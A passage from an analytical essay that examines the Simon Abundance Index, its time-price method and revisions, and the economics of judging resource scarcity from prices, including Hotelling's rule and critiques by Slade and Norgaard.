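4. Divide the population in 2025 by the population in 1980. It grew from 4.44 to 8.21 billion, or 1.85 times.
5. Multiply the two and set 1980 at 100: 3.44 × 1.85 × 100 = 636.4.

Pooley and Tupy compare resource abundance to a pizza, where personal abundance is the size of each slice and population is the number of slices. The index measures the size of the whole pizza. It grew by 4.2 percent a year, doubling about every 17 years, while personal abundance took about 25 years to double.

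At the end, the 2026 edition mixes up per-person and total abundance, describing the planet as "more than six times better supplied per capita" than in 1980. By its own figures, the average person is 3.44 times better supplied. The sixfold increase is for the whole population, which has grown by 85 percent.

The type of average used in step 2 makes a big difference to the index. In *The Simon Abundance Index 2023* (Human Progress, 2023), Pooley and Tupy describe it as geometric, the type that would have removed the bias toward Ehrlich in the 1980 bet. In 2022, when energy prices were very high, the ordinary average of the 50 nominal prices was 150 percent above its 1980 level. Hourly income was 439 percent higher, so time prices had fallen by 54 percent on that basis. The geometric average of time prices had fallen by 65.5 percent. The index for 2022 is 520 with the geometric average and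 would be about 387 with the ordinary one.

### The peak and the recovery

The index has not risen steadily. The table shows the value that each edition first published.

| Year | Fall in time prices since 1980 | What an hour's work buys (1980 = 1) | Population (1980 = 1) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 64.7% | 2.83 | 1.69 | 479.6 |
| 2018 | 72.3% | 3.62 | 1.71 | 619.0 |
| 2019 | 74.2% | 3.87 | 1.73 | 670.9 |
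| 2020 | 75.2% | 4.03 | 1.76 | 708.4 |
| 2021 | 67.9% | 3.09 | 1.78 | 548.5 |
| 2022 | 65.5% | 2.90 | 1.79 | 520.1 |
| 2023 | 70.4% | 3.38 | 1.80 | 609.4 |
| 2024 | 70.4% | 3.38 | 1.83 | 618.4 |
| 2025 | 70.9% | 3.44 | 1.85 | 636.4 |

Pooley and Tupy sometimes revise these values. They now put the 2020 peak at 700.8, whereas Human Progress' *The Simon Abundance Index 2021* (2021) put it at 708.4.

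The index fell by 22.6 percent in 2021, twice as much as in any earlier year. In *The Simon Abundance Index 2022* (Human Progress, 2022), Pooley and Tupy blame pandemic restrictions, which held back supply, and government stimulus, which increased demand. The index fell again in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Most of the recovery came in 2023, when 37 of the 50 commodities took less work to buy. The time price of natural gas in Europe fell by more than two-thirds that year, according to Human Progress.

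Dividing by the time price magnifies these swings. An hour's work buys four times as much after a 75 percent fall in time prices, ten times as much after a 90 percent fall and twenty times as much after a 95 percent fall. From 2022 to 2023, the measured fall since 1980 went from 65.5 to 70.4 percent, a change of only 4.9 percentage points that raised the index by 17 percent.

In 2025, 27 commodities became more abundant and 23 less so. The abundance of coconut oil fell the most, by 36.3 percent, and that of oranges rose the most, by 65.6 percent. In 2024, after disease and crop damage, an hour's work bought only 2.9 percent more oranges than in 1980. Pooley and Tupy correctly predicted on Human Progress that oranges would probably take less work to buy in 2025. All 50 commodities were more abundant in 2025 than in 1980, and so were commodities as a whole in each of the 42 countries.

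Even in 2025, the index was below the 670.9 that Pooley and Tupy reported for 2019, so their claim that it had "reclaimed its pre-pandemic trajectory" by 2024 is generous. An hour's work bought about 15 percent less in 2025 than in 2020, but the index fell by only about 10 percent because the population grew.

### How the method changed

In 2018 Pooley and Tupy adjusted both prices and incomes for inflation, using the same price index for both. Dividing prices by incomes cancels the adjustment, so dropping it a year later simplified the calculation without changing the result.

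They also changed how they measure hourly income. The original version divided GDP per person by the hours of the average worker, which for 2017 gave $10,495 / 1,964 = $5.34. This understates what an hour of work produces, because GDP per person averages output over everyone, including children and pensioners, while the hours are an average over workers only. Since the 2020 edition, published on Human Progress, they have divided total GDP by total hours worked.

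In the first update, the index for 2018 was 29 percent higher than the original paper's value for 2017. A real rise of that size would have exceeded the 28.4 percent rise of 1986, one of the index's best years, so much of the difference must come from changes in the data or the method. The type of average may explain part of it, because a geometric average of the original paper's 50 time prices gives about 517 for 2017 instead of 479.6. The original paper's 2017 value shouldn't be compared with the later ones.

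The original paper also calculated a "price elasticity of population", the percentage change in time prices divided by the percentage change in population. From 1980 to 2017 it was −64.7 / 69.3 = −0.934. Pooley and Tupy concluded that time prices fell by 0.934 percent for every 1 percent of population growth. The ratio doesn't show whether one caused the other. They used the elasticity to forecast that time prices would fall by another 29 percent by 2054.

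The elasticity is an awkward measure because a time price can't fall by more than 100 percent, while population growth has no such limit. If the population tripled, an increase of 200 percent, the elasticity could not fall below −0.5 even if every commodity became free. Its yearly values ranged from −16.76 to 11.00. Since 2021 Pooley and Tupy have also divided the growth in abundance by the growth in population, and the 2026 edition gives only this version, 536.4 / 85.0 = 6.3.

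The meaning of superabundance has shifted too. In 2018 it meant that the amount an hour's work buys had grown faster than the population. The population had grown by 69.3 percent, so time prices had to fall by more than 41 percent, and they fell by 64.7 percent. In 2026 Pooley and Tupy used the word for total abundance growing faster than population, a much easier test that is met whenever time prices fall at all. Coal passes only the later test, since an hour's work bought 30.7 percent more coal in 2023 than in 1980, while the population had grown by 80.2 percent.

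### Back to 1850

Tupy and Pooley's book *Superabundance* (2022) applies time prices to longer periods and more kinds of goods.

| Period | Goods | Hourly income | Average fall in time price | What an hour's work buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–2018 | 26 commodities | US blue-collar pay | 98.3% | 59 times as much |
| 1919–2019 | 42 foods | US blue-collar pay | 91.2% | 11 times as much |
| 1960–2018 | 37 commodities | world GDP per hour | 83% | 6 times as much |
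| 1979–2019 | 35 finished goods | US blue-collar pay | 72.3% | 3.6 times as much |
| 1980–2018 | 50 commodities | world GDP per hour | 71.6% | 3.5 times as much |

A factory worker in 1850 worked 2 hours and 50 minutes to buy a pound of sugar. By 2021 it took 35 seconds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What the Avengers can tell us about the economy* (2022).

Most of the fall in time prices since 1850 comes from higher pay. Grover (2022), in *Book Review*, gives blue-collar pay as $0.06 an hour in 1850 and $32.06 in 2018, a more than 500-fold increase. A 98.3 percent fall in time prices therefore implies that nominal commodity prices rose about ninefold. Tupy and Pooley's book uses American pay for the longest series because they could not calculate a world hourly income that far back.

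The series that starts in 1960 avoids using the high prices of 1980 as its baseline. Time prices still fell by 83 percent, and by 90 percent or more for rubber, tea, coffee and cotton. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl notes in Economist Writing Every Day's *"Superabundance" Review* (2022) that the exceptions were gold and crude oil, which took Americans slightly more work to buy in 2018 than in 1960.

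For finished goods, Tupy and Pooley compared items in the 1979 Sears Christmas catalog with similar ones at Walmart in 2019. Only a gold necklace took more work to buy in 2019, about 3 percent more, according to a review from the Independent Institute. The book has little on services, which Horpedahl says make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending.

### Why working time?

The idea of time prices predates Tupy and Pooley. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the real price of everything is "the toil and trouble of acquiring it". Simon sometimes used time prices, and in 2016 the economists Michael Cox and Richard Alm applied them to the metals in the bet. They found that the metals were 22.4 percent cheaper in 2015 than in 1980 after adjusting for inflation, and 41.8 percent cheaper when priced in hours of American work.

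The strongest reason Tupy and Pooley give for using time prices is that innovation both makes some goods cheaper and raises workers' pay by making them more productive. A real price captures only part of this, so the time price is a better measure of whether people can afford more copper or rice.

They also use time prices to avoid disputes over how to measure inflation, like the one over copper, because a time price needs no price index. It needs no exchange-rate adjustment either, so a researcher can compare the work needed to buy bread in 1850s France and in New York today.

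Another argument is that everyone has 24 hours in a day, so measuring gains in time makes it possible to compare who gains most. In Grover's account of the book, an Indian worker needed about seven hours in 1960 to buy a day's rice and now needs less than one. For a worker in Indiana, the time needed to buy a day's wheat fell from an hour to 7.5 minutes. Both time prices fell by about 87 percent, but the Indian worker gained about six hours a day and the American less than one.

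Other items on their list add little. One is that governments can print money but not time, yet inflation already cancels out of the calculation.

Calculating a time price requires choosing an hourly income instead of a price index. Tupy and Pooley found that the time price of the bet's five metals fell by 89.2 percent from 1900 to 2018 for American blue-collar workers and by 82.6 percent for unskilled workers. An hour's work therefore bought 9.3 times as much metal in 2018 as in 1900 for blue-collar workers and 5.75 times as much for unskilled workers. Horpedahl argues that the choice of income hardly matters for the United States after 1973, because average, median and unskilled wages have followed the same trend since then.

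## How much of the index's rise comes from cheaper commodities?

Cheaper commodities account for roughly a quarter to a third of the index's rise since 1980, on the most natural reading of Pooley and Tupy's figures. The rest comes from higher hourly earnings and a larger population.

### Splitting the index into three factors

The newer editions skip the adjustment for inflation, but the 2018 paper still includes it, so its figures show each factor separately. From 1980 to 2017, according to Pooley and Tupy:

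- The basket's price rose 62.7 percent in cash. Prices in general rose 156 percent on the GDP deflator, an index that covers everything an economy produces. The real price therefore fell by 36.3 percent, and the same real income bought 1 / 0.637 = 1.57 times as much.
- Real hourly income rose 80.1 percent, a factor of 1.80.
- Population rose 69.3 percent, a factor of 1.69.

The three factors multiply to about 4.79, which gives the index of about 479 for 2017. Because they multiply, their percentages can't be added up, but their logarithms can, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each factor's share of that sum is its share of the rise.

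| | 1980–2017 | Share of the rise | 1980–2025 (estimate) | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper commodities | 1.57 | 29% | 1.87 | 34% |
| Higher hourly income | 1.80 | 38% | 1.84 | 33% |
| More people | 1.69 | 34% | 1.85 | 33% |
| Index (1980 = 100) | 479 | | 636 | |

If real commodity prices had not changed between 1980 and 2017, the index would still have reached about 305. If incomes and population had stayed the same instead, it would have reached 157.

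Most of the 305 comes from growth in world income (income per person times population), which rose 2.76-fold in real terms over those years. The rest comes from a 9.4 percent fall in the hours each worker puts in. The index is therefore close to a measure of world GDP in baskets of commodities, and it goes up whenever the world economy grows faster than real commodity prices.

Incomes played no part in the 1980 bet. Pooley and Tupy calculated in Cato Unbound that Ehrlich would have owed $627.57 instead of $576.07 if the two sides had used time prices. Cheaper metals account for almost 90 percent of the increase in how much metal an hour's work bought over that decade. Lower prices account for 43 percent of the equivalent increase for the 50 commodities from 1980 to 2017.

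The 2026 edition gives population and personal abundance but not prices and incomes separately, so the 2025 figures for prices and incomes are estimates. Hourly income was 5.39 times its 1980 level in 2022, and its growth since then can be worked out from single commodities. Coconut oil cost 63 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, on World Bank prices, and Human Progress reports that its abundance fell by 36.3 percent, which implies that hourly income rose by 4 percent. At that rate, hourly income would have reached about 6.1 times its 1980 level by 2025, while the GDP deflator rose about 3.3-fold.

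Comparing prices directly gives a lower share. The World Bank lists 2025 prices for 38 of the 50 commodities, and their average real price was about 36 percent lower than in 1980, whereas the estimate implies 47 percent. On that basis, cheaper commodities account for 27 percent of the index's rise. The World Bank has replaced several series since 1980, so neither figure is exact.

### How the price index changes the answer

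The index as a whole needs no adjustment for inflation, but splitting its rise between cheaper commodities and higher incomes does. Consumer prices rose more than the GDP deflator from 1980 to 2017, so using them instead raises the share due to cheaper commodities from 29 to 39 percent and lowers the share due to higher incomes from 38 to 28 percent.

If the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1 percent a year, as in the earlier example of a metal's price over a century, real commodity prices fell by only 21 percent, and that fall accounts for 15 percent of the rise in the Simon Abundance Index. Population growth accounts for 34 percent whichever price index is used.

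### Multiplying by population

From 1980 to 2025 the world's population grew by a factor of 1.85. The index would therefore have stayed at 100 even if an hour's work had bought 46 percent less in 2025 than in 1980 (1 / 1.85 = 0.54). Goods that took an hour to earn in 1980 would then have taken an hour and 51 minutes.

The index has risen even in years when commodities became less affordable. Pooley and Tupy's 2018 paper uses the term "emerging abundance" for years when time prices rose, but more slowly than population. Four of the 37 years fit this description. In each, an hour's work bought less than the year before, but the index went up. In another 12 years, time prices rose faster than population and the index fell.

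Multiplying by population also hides price rises for single commodities. Five of the 50 cost more in real terms in 2017 than in 1980: bananas, chicken, copper, fish meal and zinc. Zinc cost 49 percent more. Because incomes rose faster, an hour's work still bought 1.21 times as much zinc, and after multiplying by population, the index rates zinc as about twice as abundant as in 1980.

Pooley and Tupy include population because Simon and Ehrlich were arguing about whether a larger population makes resources scarcer for everyone, and personal abundance alone doesn't measure how many people are supplied. In Pooley and Tupy's pizza comparison, a world that serves twice as many slices of the same size has made twice as much pizza. That increase is worth counting because Ehrlich thought it would be impossible.

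The pizza doesn't correspond to any actual quantity of goods. An hour's work bought about 4.3 times as much wheat in 2025 as in 1980, so by this method wheat became about eight times as abundant for the world as a whole. Over the same period, the actual harvest less than doubled, from around 440 million tons to a little over 800 million, and the supply per person hardly changed. People can afford far more wheat than before, but they don't want to eat four times as much, and if they tried to buy that much, the price would rise sharply.

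A total is also a poor guide to how well off anyone is. If an hour's work buys 10 kilos of rice in a country of 10 people and 2 kilos in a country of 100, the second country has twice the total, even though each person there earns only a fifth as much rice per hour.

Shankar, a doctoral student in economics, made a similar objection in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?*, a reply to a member of the public and one of the few independent appraisals of the index. He pointed out that putting population growth in the numerator reinforces the index's upward movement. It also affects the ratio of abundance growth to population growth, which is 6.3 in the 2026 edition. If an hour's work bought the same amount as in 1980, that ratio would still be 1, because total abundance would grow only as fast as the population. A ratio above zero is therefore not evidence that population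 growth helped.

### Whose hour of work?

Shankar also objected to the index's use of GDP per hour worked to measure income, because GDP includes profits, rents and the earnings of the very rich. He concluded that this overstates the hourly wage and so understates how long people have to work to buy things.

He is right about the level, but the index depends only on growth, so the overstatement matters only if the gap between GDP per hour and wages has widened. Many economists think workers' share of income has fallen somewhat since 1980. If it had fallen from 65 to 60 percent, an hour's work would buy about 8 percent less than the index implies, and the 2025 value would be about 587 instead of 636, a modest correction.

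Inequality among workers is harder to account for, because it has fallen between countries but grown within many of them. In their Cato Unbound debate with critics, Pooley and Tupy's side cited estimates by the economist Branko Milanovic that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.61 in 1980 to 0.45 in 2017. This suggests that the typical person's income grew faster than the average, which would make the index too low. But those estimates treat everyone in a country as having its average income, so they leave out the growth of inequality within countries such as the United States and China.

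The 2018 paper doesn't adjust for inequality. Pooley and Tupy defend this in a note, saying that the index consists of basic commodities, "not yachts or Lamborghinis", and that the poor gain most when food gets cheaper. Poor families do spend a larger share of their income on food. But the index can also rise because other people's incomes went up, which doesn't help a family whose own pay has stayed flat.

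Their figures for the bet's five metals show how much the choice of income can matter over a longer period. From 1900 to 2018, the metals' abundance in the United States, including population growth, rose 40-fold measured against blue-collar pay and 25-fold against unskilled pay. Part of the gap exists because the blue-collar figure is total compensation, which normally includes benefits, while the unskilled figure is a wage. If Horpedahl is right that American wages have followed the same trend since 1973, most of the rest of the gap arose before then.

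The comparison of 42 countries is the clearest evidence of how much the index's rise depends on income. According to the Independent Institute, time prices fell by 97.5 percent in China and 71 percent in the United States from 1980 to 2018. An hour's work therefore bought 40 times as much in China and 3.4 times as much in the United States. Because the 50 commodity prices are world prices, the same for both countries, the whole difference, a factor of nearly 12, comes from faster growth in Chinese incomes.

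Pooley and Tupy assume that countries outside the 42 gained at the average rate. That assumption is less conservative for sub-Saharan Africa, where income per person rose 74 percent between 1952 and 2019 while the world average rose 364 percent, according to figures from their own side in Cato Unbound.

### Starting in 1960 instead of 1980

Commodity prices were high in 1980, so starting the index that year makes its rise larger. Aluminum cost $1,775 a ton that year and $992 two years later, according to the World Bank.

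Before the index existed, Tupy's *Julian Simon Was Right*, published by the Cato Institute, compared the prices of 42 commodities in 1960 and 2016. After inflation, 19 became cheaper and 23 more expensive. Their average real price rose by 33 percent, according to FEE, a libertarian foundation. Over the same period, population grew by 145 percent and real income per person by 183 percent. Only oil, gold and silver rose in price by more than income per person.

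These figures are enough for a rough index with 1960 as 100:

2.45 × 2.83 / 1.33 = 5.2

The index reaches about 520, a rise similar to the one since 1980, but none of the rise comes from cheaper commodities. If prices had not changed, the index would have reached about 690.

The 33 percent average rise in commodity prices is probably too high, for two reasons. First, gold rose 530 percent, oil 367 percent and silver 234 percent, and without these three the average rise is about 7 percent. Second, the World Bank adjusts commodity prices by the export prices of manufactured goods, which rose less than American consumer prices. If we use consumer prices instead, oil rose 224 percent and the average price of all the commodities fell about 8 percent, so cheaper commodities account for about 4 percent of the index's rise.

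Reason's *Humans Innovate Their Way Out of Scarcity* gives a more favorable figure, a 20 percent fall in the World Bank's price index for non-energy commodities between 1960 and 2015. Even with that fall, cheaper commodities would account for only 11 percent of the rise in the Simon Abundance Index, compared with 29 percent over the 2018 paper's period.

In Tupy and Pooley's book, the gain in what an hour's work buys is larger from 1960 than from 1980, so the earlier start doesn't weaken the claim that people can afford more. It mainly changes the explanation, because incomes grew so much between 1960 and 1980 while commodities were getting more expensive.

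The result is very different if the index starts in 2000, when prices were low. The World Bank's yearly data for ten commodities, including aluminum, coal, beef and cocoa, show that their average price rose 114 percent by 2016. World income per person rose by about 85 percent before adjusting for inflation, so the average person could buy about 14 percent less of them. But population grew by 22 percent, so an index of these ten commodities built like Pooley and Tupy's would have risen by about 5 percent. Ten commodities, most of them farm products, can't represent all 50, but the example shows that the population factor can make the index rise even when the average person can buy less.

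### Oranges and crude oil

The index gives oranges the same weight as crude oil, which is a serious flaw for some periods but makes little difference to the rise since 1980. In 1975 oil accounted for 24 percent of the value of the 40 commodities Jacks studied. Giving oil that weight, and sharing the rest equally among the other 49 commodities, raises the 2017 index from 480 to about 490, because oil was expensive in 1980 and its time price fell by more than the average.

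The same change applied to the figures since 1960 lowers the index from about 520 to about 335. Oil was cheap in 1960, so giving it more weight makes commodities as a whole much more expensive. The weights and the starting year can't be judged separately, and the index happens to start in a year when equal weights distort the result only slightly.

Equal weights also limit the effect of data errors. According to Human Progress' *The Simon Abundance Index 2025* (2025), lamb gained the most of all 50 commodities, with an hour's work buying 6.7 times as much in 2024 as in 1980. With the World Bank's current price for 2024 and the 1980 price in the 2018 paper, the gain is about threefold. The World Bank replaced its lamb series in 2024 and now tracks frozen lamb flaps shipped to China, so the gain depends on which lamb is measured. Using the lower figure would reduce the index by only about 1.5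 percent.

### Raw materials and what people buy

Consumers don't directly buy most of the commodities in the basket. The World Bank's wheat price is an export price at ports on the Gulf of Mexico, its banana price is for truckloads at the same ports, and its iron ore price is for delivery to China. The price of bread also covers milling, baking, transport and the shop's rent, so a large fall in the price of wheat may make bread only slightly cheaper.

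Raw materials also account for a small part of spending. Jacks's 40 commodities were worth $8.7 trillion in 2011, about 12 percent of world GDP. The index leaves out the prices of housing, health care and education, which make up much of a household's budget.

Pooley and Tupy's other results partly answer this objection. In the United States, time prices of the finished goods in the Sears catalog fell by about as much as those of commodities. So the index is not misleading for manufactured goods, although it does not measure rent or hospital bills.

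Raw prices can also understate what people gain, because people have become more efficient at using commodities. Tupy and Pooley updated the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of light. An hour of light took 5.37 hours of work in 1800 and takes about 0.16 seconds of work now, according to The New York Times. Energy has become cheaper relative to wages, but most of an improvement that large must come from better lamps, which an index of coal and gas prices leaves out.

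### What the index does measure

The index multiplies how much an average hour of work could buy on world commodity markets by the number of people. Its most useful part is personal abundance, 3.44 for 2025, which is the figure for judging whether scarce raw materials are making the average worker poorer. Since 1980, they clearly have not. This result doesn't depend much on how commodities are weighted, and the gain is larger when measured from 1960.

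People disagree over whether to call a commodity more abundant when its price rises but incomes rise faster. In a review of *Superabundance* for AIER, a free-market research institute, the reviewer imagines incomes rising by 20 percent and the price of copper by 5 percent, and takes the resulting fall in copper's time price as a sign of greater abundance.

Copper has become more abundant for the buyer, but someone who wants a ton of it has to give up 5 percent more of other goods than before. If the price rises because miners have to dig poorer ore, Ehrlich would call that growing scarcity, but the index would still go up as long as people got better at making other things.

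## Can a falling price show that a resource is not running out?

Copper can become easier to afford even while it gets harder to mine. The price of a mineral can also fall for decades while people use up a fixed stock of it, even if everyone knows exactly how much is left.

A resource's price is the cost of extracting one more unit plus a scarcity rent, which the owner can charge because the stock is limited. Better technology can lower the extraction cost while depletion raises the rent, and buyers see only the total.

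### Hotelling's rule

The economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how fast the rent should rise. According to *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois 2009), he was answering conservationists who claimed that private owners would use up minerals too quickly.

Suppose a mine owner makes $10 a ton after extraction costs, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the owner sells a ton today and invests the profit, it will be worth $10.50 next year.

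- If owners expect a rent below $10.50 next year, they sell now. The extra supply lowers today's price, and because less is left for next year, next year's price goes up.
- If they expect more than $10.50, they hold back. Today's price goes up and next year's goes down.

Prices settle only when owners expect a rent of exactly $10.50, so that waiting pays as well as selling. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so the rent rises at the rate of interest:

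*P* = *C* + *R*(1 + *r*)^*t*

*P* is the price after *t* years, *C* is the extraction cost in that year, *R* is the rent at the start and *r* is the interest rate. The price rises much more slowly than the rent. If the extraction cost stays at $90, a 5 percent rise in the rent, from $10 to $10.50, raises the price by 0.5 percent.

The price keeps rising until it reaches the cost of a substitute, and owners who have judged correctly sell their last ton at that moment. The rent they can charge today depends on how far away that moment is.

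Hotelling knew that his model was simplified. Companies usually start with the ore that is cheapest to mine, so each ton they take makes later tons more expensive to mine. The rent then rises at less than the rate of interest and may fall. Mining ends when the next ton would cost more to mine than buyers will pay. At that point the rent is zero and ore remains in the ground, much as in the MIT team's chromium model.

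### Barnett and Morse's test

Rents are hard to observe, so Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse looked at extraction cost. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), they measured how much labor and capital American producers needed for each unit of farm products, minerals, timber and fish between 1870 and 1957. Worsening land and ore should have raised the amount needed per unit, but for most materials it fell.

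Timber was the exception, and sawlogs in particular became scarcer, according to the US Forest Service's *Trends in economic scarcity of U. S. timber commodities*. Lumber prices rose relative to those of manufactured goods for about 150 years, then leveled off after the Second World War. *Productive and exchange scarcity*, a study of American forest products, finds this consistent with a theory in which prices rise while old-growth forest is being cut and stop rising once planted trees replace it.

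Later research mostly supported Barnett and Morse. *Increasing resource scarcity* compared their figures with costs after 1957 and found that scarcity was still generally decreasing. But Hall and Hall (1984) found that energy and forest products became scarcer in the 1970s.

Extraction cost is also a flawed test of scarcity. Norgaard (1986), in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, pointed out that studies of extraction cost count only the mining company's own labor and capital. They leave out the labor and capital in the fuel, services and equipment it buys, so a mine that replaces its own workers with contractors seems to need less labor. Costs can also fall because companies don't know where the best deposits are and so don't use them first. American oil and gas companies, for example, kept moving to new fields that were more productive than their old ones.

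The mineral economist John Tilton adds that extraction cost depends on the ore that companies are mining now, not on the ore they will have to mine next (Tilton 2001, *Imperfect Measures*).

### A price that falls while the stock runs out

Suppose extraction cost starts at $90 a ton and falls by 2 percent a year, while the rent starts at $10 and rises by 5 percent a year, as Hotelling's rule requires. A substitute is available at about $147 a ton. Everyone knows the size of the stock from the beginning.

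| Year | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.00 | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| 10 | $73.54 | $16.29 | $89.83 |
| 19 | $61.31 | $25.27 | $86.58 |
| 35 | $44.38 | $55.16 | $99.54 |
| 50 | $32.78 | $114.67 | $147.45 |

At first, technology takes about $1.80 a year off the price and the rent adds 50 cents. By year 19 the two changes are nearly equal, and after that the rent adds more than technology takes off. The price returns to about $100 in year 35, and in year 50 buyers switch to the substitute as the stock runs out.

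Someone who projected the trend of the first 19 years would expect a price of about $68 in year 50, less than half the actual price. Barnett and Morse's test would do even worse, because extraction cost falls every year until the last ton is gone, and only the rent rises throughout.

The price is misleading for longer when the rent is smaller. If the rent starts at $5 and the extraction cost at $95, the price falls for 30 years and doesn't return to $100 until about year 53.

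Small scarcity rents seem to be normal. Livernois reports an estimate that the rent on Canadian nickel was at most 5 percent of the metal's value when the country's known reserves were about 70 times yearly output. Nickel sold for much more than it cost to extract, but most of the difference came from the market power of one dominant company.

### Did prices follow a U-shape?

Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, built a model in which the price also falls and then rises. This happens because technology cuts costs by less each year, while ore gets poorer and the rent rises.

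She tested this on the real prices of 11 metals and fuels and on an index of minerals from 1870 to 1978. Straight trend lines gave no clear result, since some sloped up and others down. When she fitted curves instead, all 12 fell and then rose. The curvature was statistically significant for every series except lead. Copper's curve reached its lowest point in the 1930s and aluminum's around 1960. She concluded that nonrenewable resources were becoming scarcer.

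Margaret Slade's data ended in 1978, just after a decade of oil shocks and high metal prices, which raised the end of her U-shaped price curves. Peter Berck and Michael Roberts added 13 years of data and found no statistical basis for concluding that prices had turned upward for good. Other researchers who also used a longer record did find U-shaped curves for most of the commodities.

Lee and colleagues, who had rejected the random walk for all 11 resources, thought straight trends with occasional breaks might describe the prices better than curves. Seven of the 11 prices were falling in the period up to 1990. The researchers also tested how well each approach predicted the prices of eight metals from 1991 to 2002. Adding a curve improved the predictions for tin and, to some extent, iron, but not for the other six.

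Most of these prices then rose sharply. From 2001 to 2007, copper rose by 26 percent a year relative to producer prices and nickel by 36 percent. Livernois argued that Hotelling's rule can't explain increases that fast and that it would be unwise to expect them to continue. U-shaped prices are possible in theory, but the evidence that they have occurred is weak.

### Do the owners know?

Norgaard, an economist at Berkeley, objected to inferring scarcity from prices. Economic theory explains how well-informed owners behave when a resource is scarce. Researchers who study price trends reason backward, from behavior to scarcity, which works only if the owners already know how scarce the resource is.

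If resource owners know whether a resource is scarce, Norgaard wrote, economists could simply ask one of them. If they don't know, prices may reflect their ignorance. In *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* he added that nobody can tell whether owners know without already knowing whether the resource is scarce. Giorgos Kallis used the same argument against Tupy and Pooley in Cato Unbound, saying that prices reflect investors' beliefs more than long-term physical scarcity.

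The usual reply is that owners have strong reasons to find out. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon noted that anyone who expects copper to become scarce can buy it now. They don't have to wait 20 years for the shortage to profit, because the price rises as soon as other people accept the evidence. Futures contracts, which fix a price today for delivery later, let people without a mine or a warehouse do the same. The price then combines what many people know, and each of them loses money if they are wrong.

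This answers part of Norgaard's objection. No single owner has to know the whole stock, and owners' trades are better evidence than their answers to questions, because an owner can exaggerate scarcity in an answer without losing money. Tilton suggests asking whether the market's judgment has long conflicted with the best available evidence, which researchers can check.

But trading can't combine knowledge that nobody has. If no company has drilled a region, no trader can know what is there. Traders can also be wrong together, as they were in 1980, when high metal prices partly reflected fears of a scarcity that didn't occur in the next decade.

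Timber auctions provide some evidence that knowledge matters. Logging companies bid publicly for the right to cut old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, and their bids directly measure scarcity rent. Livernois and two colleagues found that the bids were consistent with Hotelling's rule at a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent. A similar test on an underground mine implied a negative interest rate, and data from 14 Canadian copper mines didn't fit the rule either.

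One reason, Livernois suggests, is that loggers could see the trees, so their estimates of how much old forest remained probably changed little, while mining companies keep revising theirs. The forestry test was weak because the bids were so volatile, but the contrast is what one would expect from Norgaard's argument. Prices are most reliable for judging scarcity when people can count what is left.

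### Relative and absolute scarcity

Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that Simon and Ehrlich both misunderstood what prices measure. He thinks the price of a resource reflects how scarce it is compared with other resources, not how much of it is left. On his account, Simon won because other factors affected metal prices in the 1980s more than the rise in absolute scarcity did.

A good objection to real prices is that they can miss a decline in resources that makes all goods equally harder to produce. Suppose soils and ores everywhere deteriorated so much that every good took 20 percent more work to produce. Consumer prices would rise along with the price of copper, and copper's real price would stay the same.

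The objection is weaker against time prices. In the same example, an hour's work would buy 17 percent less of everything, so the time price of copper would rise. Simon considered the price relative to wages the most important measure, and it would rise in a general shortage of this kind. But a falling time price doesn't prove there is no shortage, since workers may have become more productive in other ways.

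Norgaard made a related point about substitutes. Power companies can replace copper with aluminum, but this doesn't show how scarce the two metals are together, so economists should ask whether electrical conductors are becoming scarce, not just copper. The answer is reassuring for conductors, because aluminum is among the most common elements in the Earth's crust. The argument matters more for materials whose substitutes are also scarce.

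### How early does a price give warning?

Another argument is that a material's price is a poor guide to how much is left until the stock is nearly gone, because before then governments, cartels and speculators affect the price far more than the remaining stock does. Meadows described this argument in her 1991 column and thought it was at least partly right.

Hotelling's rule helps explain why. Suppose everyone knows that copper will run out, and that the rent will then be $10,000 a ton, about what a ton of copper cost in 2025. At 5 percent interest, the rent today depends on the date:

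- 100 years away: $76
- 50 years away: $872
- 20 years away: $3,769
- 10 years away: $6,139

Even if every owner were perfectly informed, a shortage that was certain to come in 100 years would therefore raise today's price by less than 1 percent, and ordinary fluctuations would hide the increase completely. But a shortage 20 years away would raise the price by more than a third, so the warning would come well in advance. With a lower interest rate, it would come earlier. At 2 percent, the rent would be $1,380 a century before the shortage.

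Uncertainty makes the warning harder to notice. Livernois simulated a price over 100 periods using Hotelling's rule, with improving technology, four surprise discoveries and small random shocks. The price eventually turned upward, but he wrote that an economist who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would struggle to find any sign of the rule.

The interest rate also raises a moral question about future generations. Norgaard pointed out that they can't bid for copper today, so prices depend on what the current generation wants. If later generations owned part of the stock, the rent might be different. A low price today may correctly reflect how little a distant shortage matters to current owners.

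### Price or tons?

Simon judged scarcity by price rather than by the tons remaining, because he cared about what a material does for people. He argued that a scarce material would never run out suddenly, because people would stockpile it long beforehand and its price would rise. He accepted that price controls and cartels could distort prices, and suggested looking at production costs in such cases.

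He also looked at the share of income people spend on raw materials. Farming, mining and other extractive industries fell from 23 percent of American output in 1919 to 3.7 percent in 1988. This share measures what people pay for raw materials, but not how much they would lose without them.

The failure of physical forecasts supports Simon. Tilton divided 1999 reserves by yearly output and got 17 years for silver, 21 for lead and 25 for zinc. He did this to show why such figures mislead. If those reserves had been all there was, the metals would have run out in 2016, 2020 and 2024, but mines still produce all three.

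Forecasts that allowed for new discoveries have failed too. Livernois cites a 1987 US Geological Survey estimate that gave at most a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels of oil remained for companies to discover and develop. Over the next two decades the world pumped 478 billion barrels and ended with larger proved reserves than before.

One of Simon's own examples is less convincing. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook forecast that mercury would become much more expensive, and its price soon fell. Simon called this an engineering forecast, but by his own account, Cook had partly relied on a recent rise in prices and fitted the same type of curve that Slade used. Price forecasts can fail for the same reasons as physical ones.

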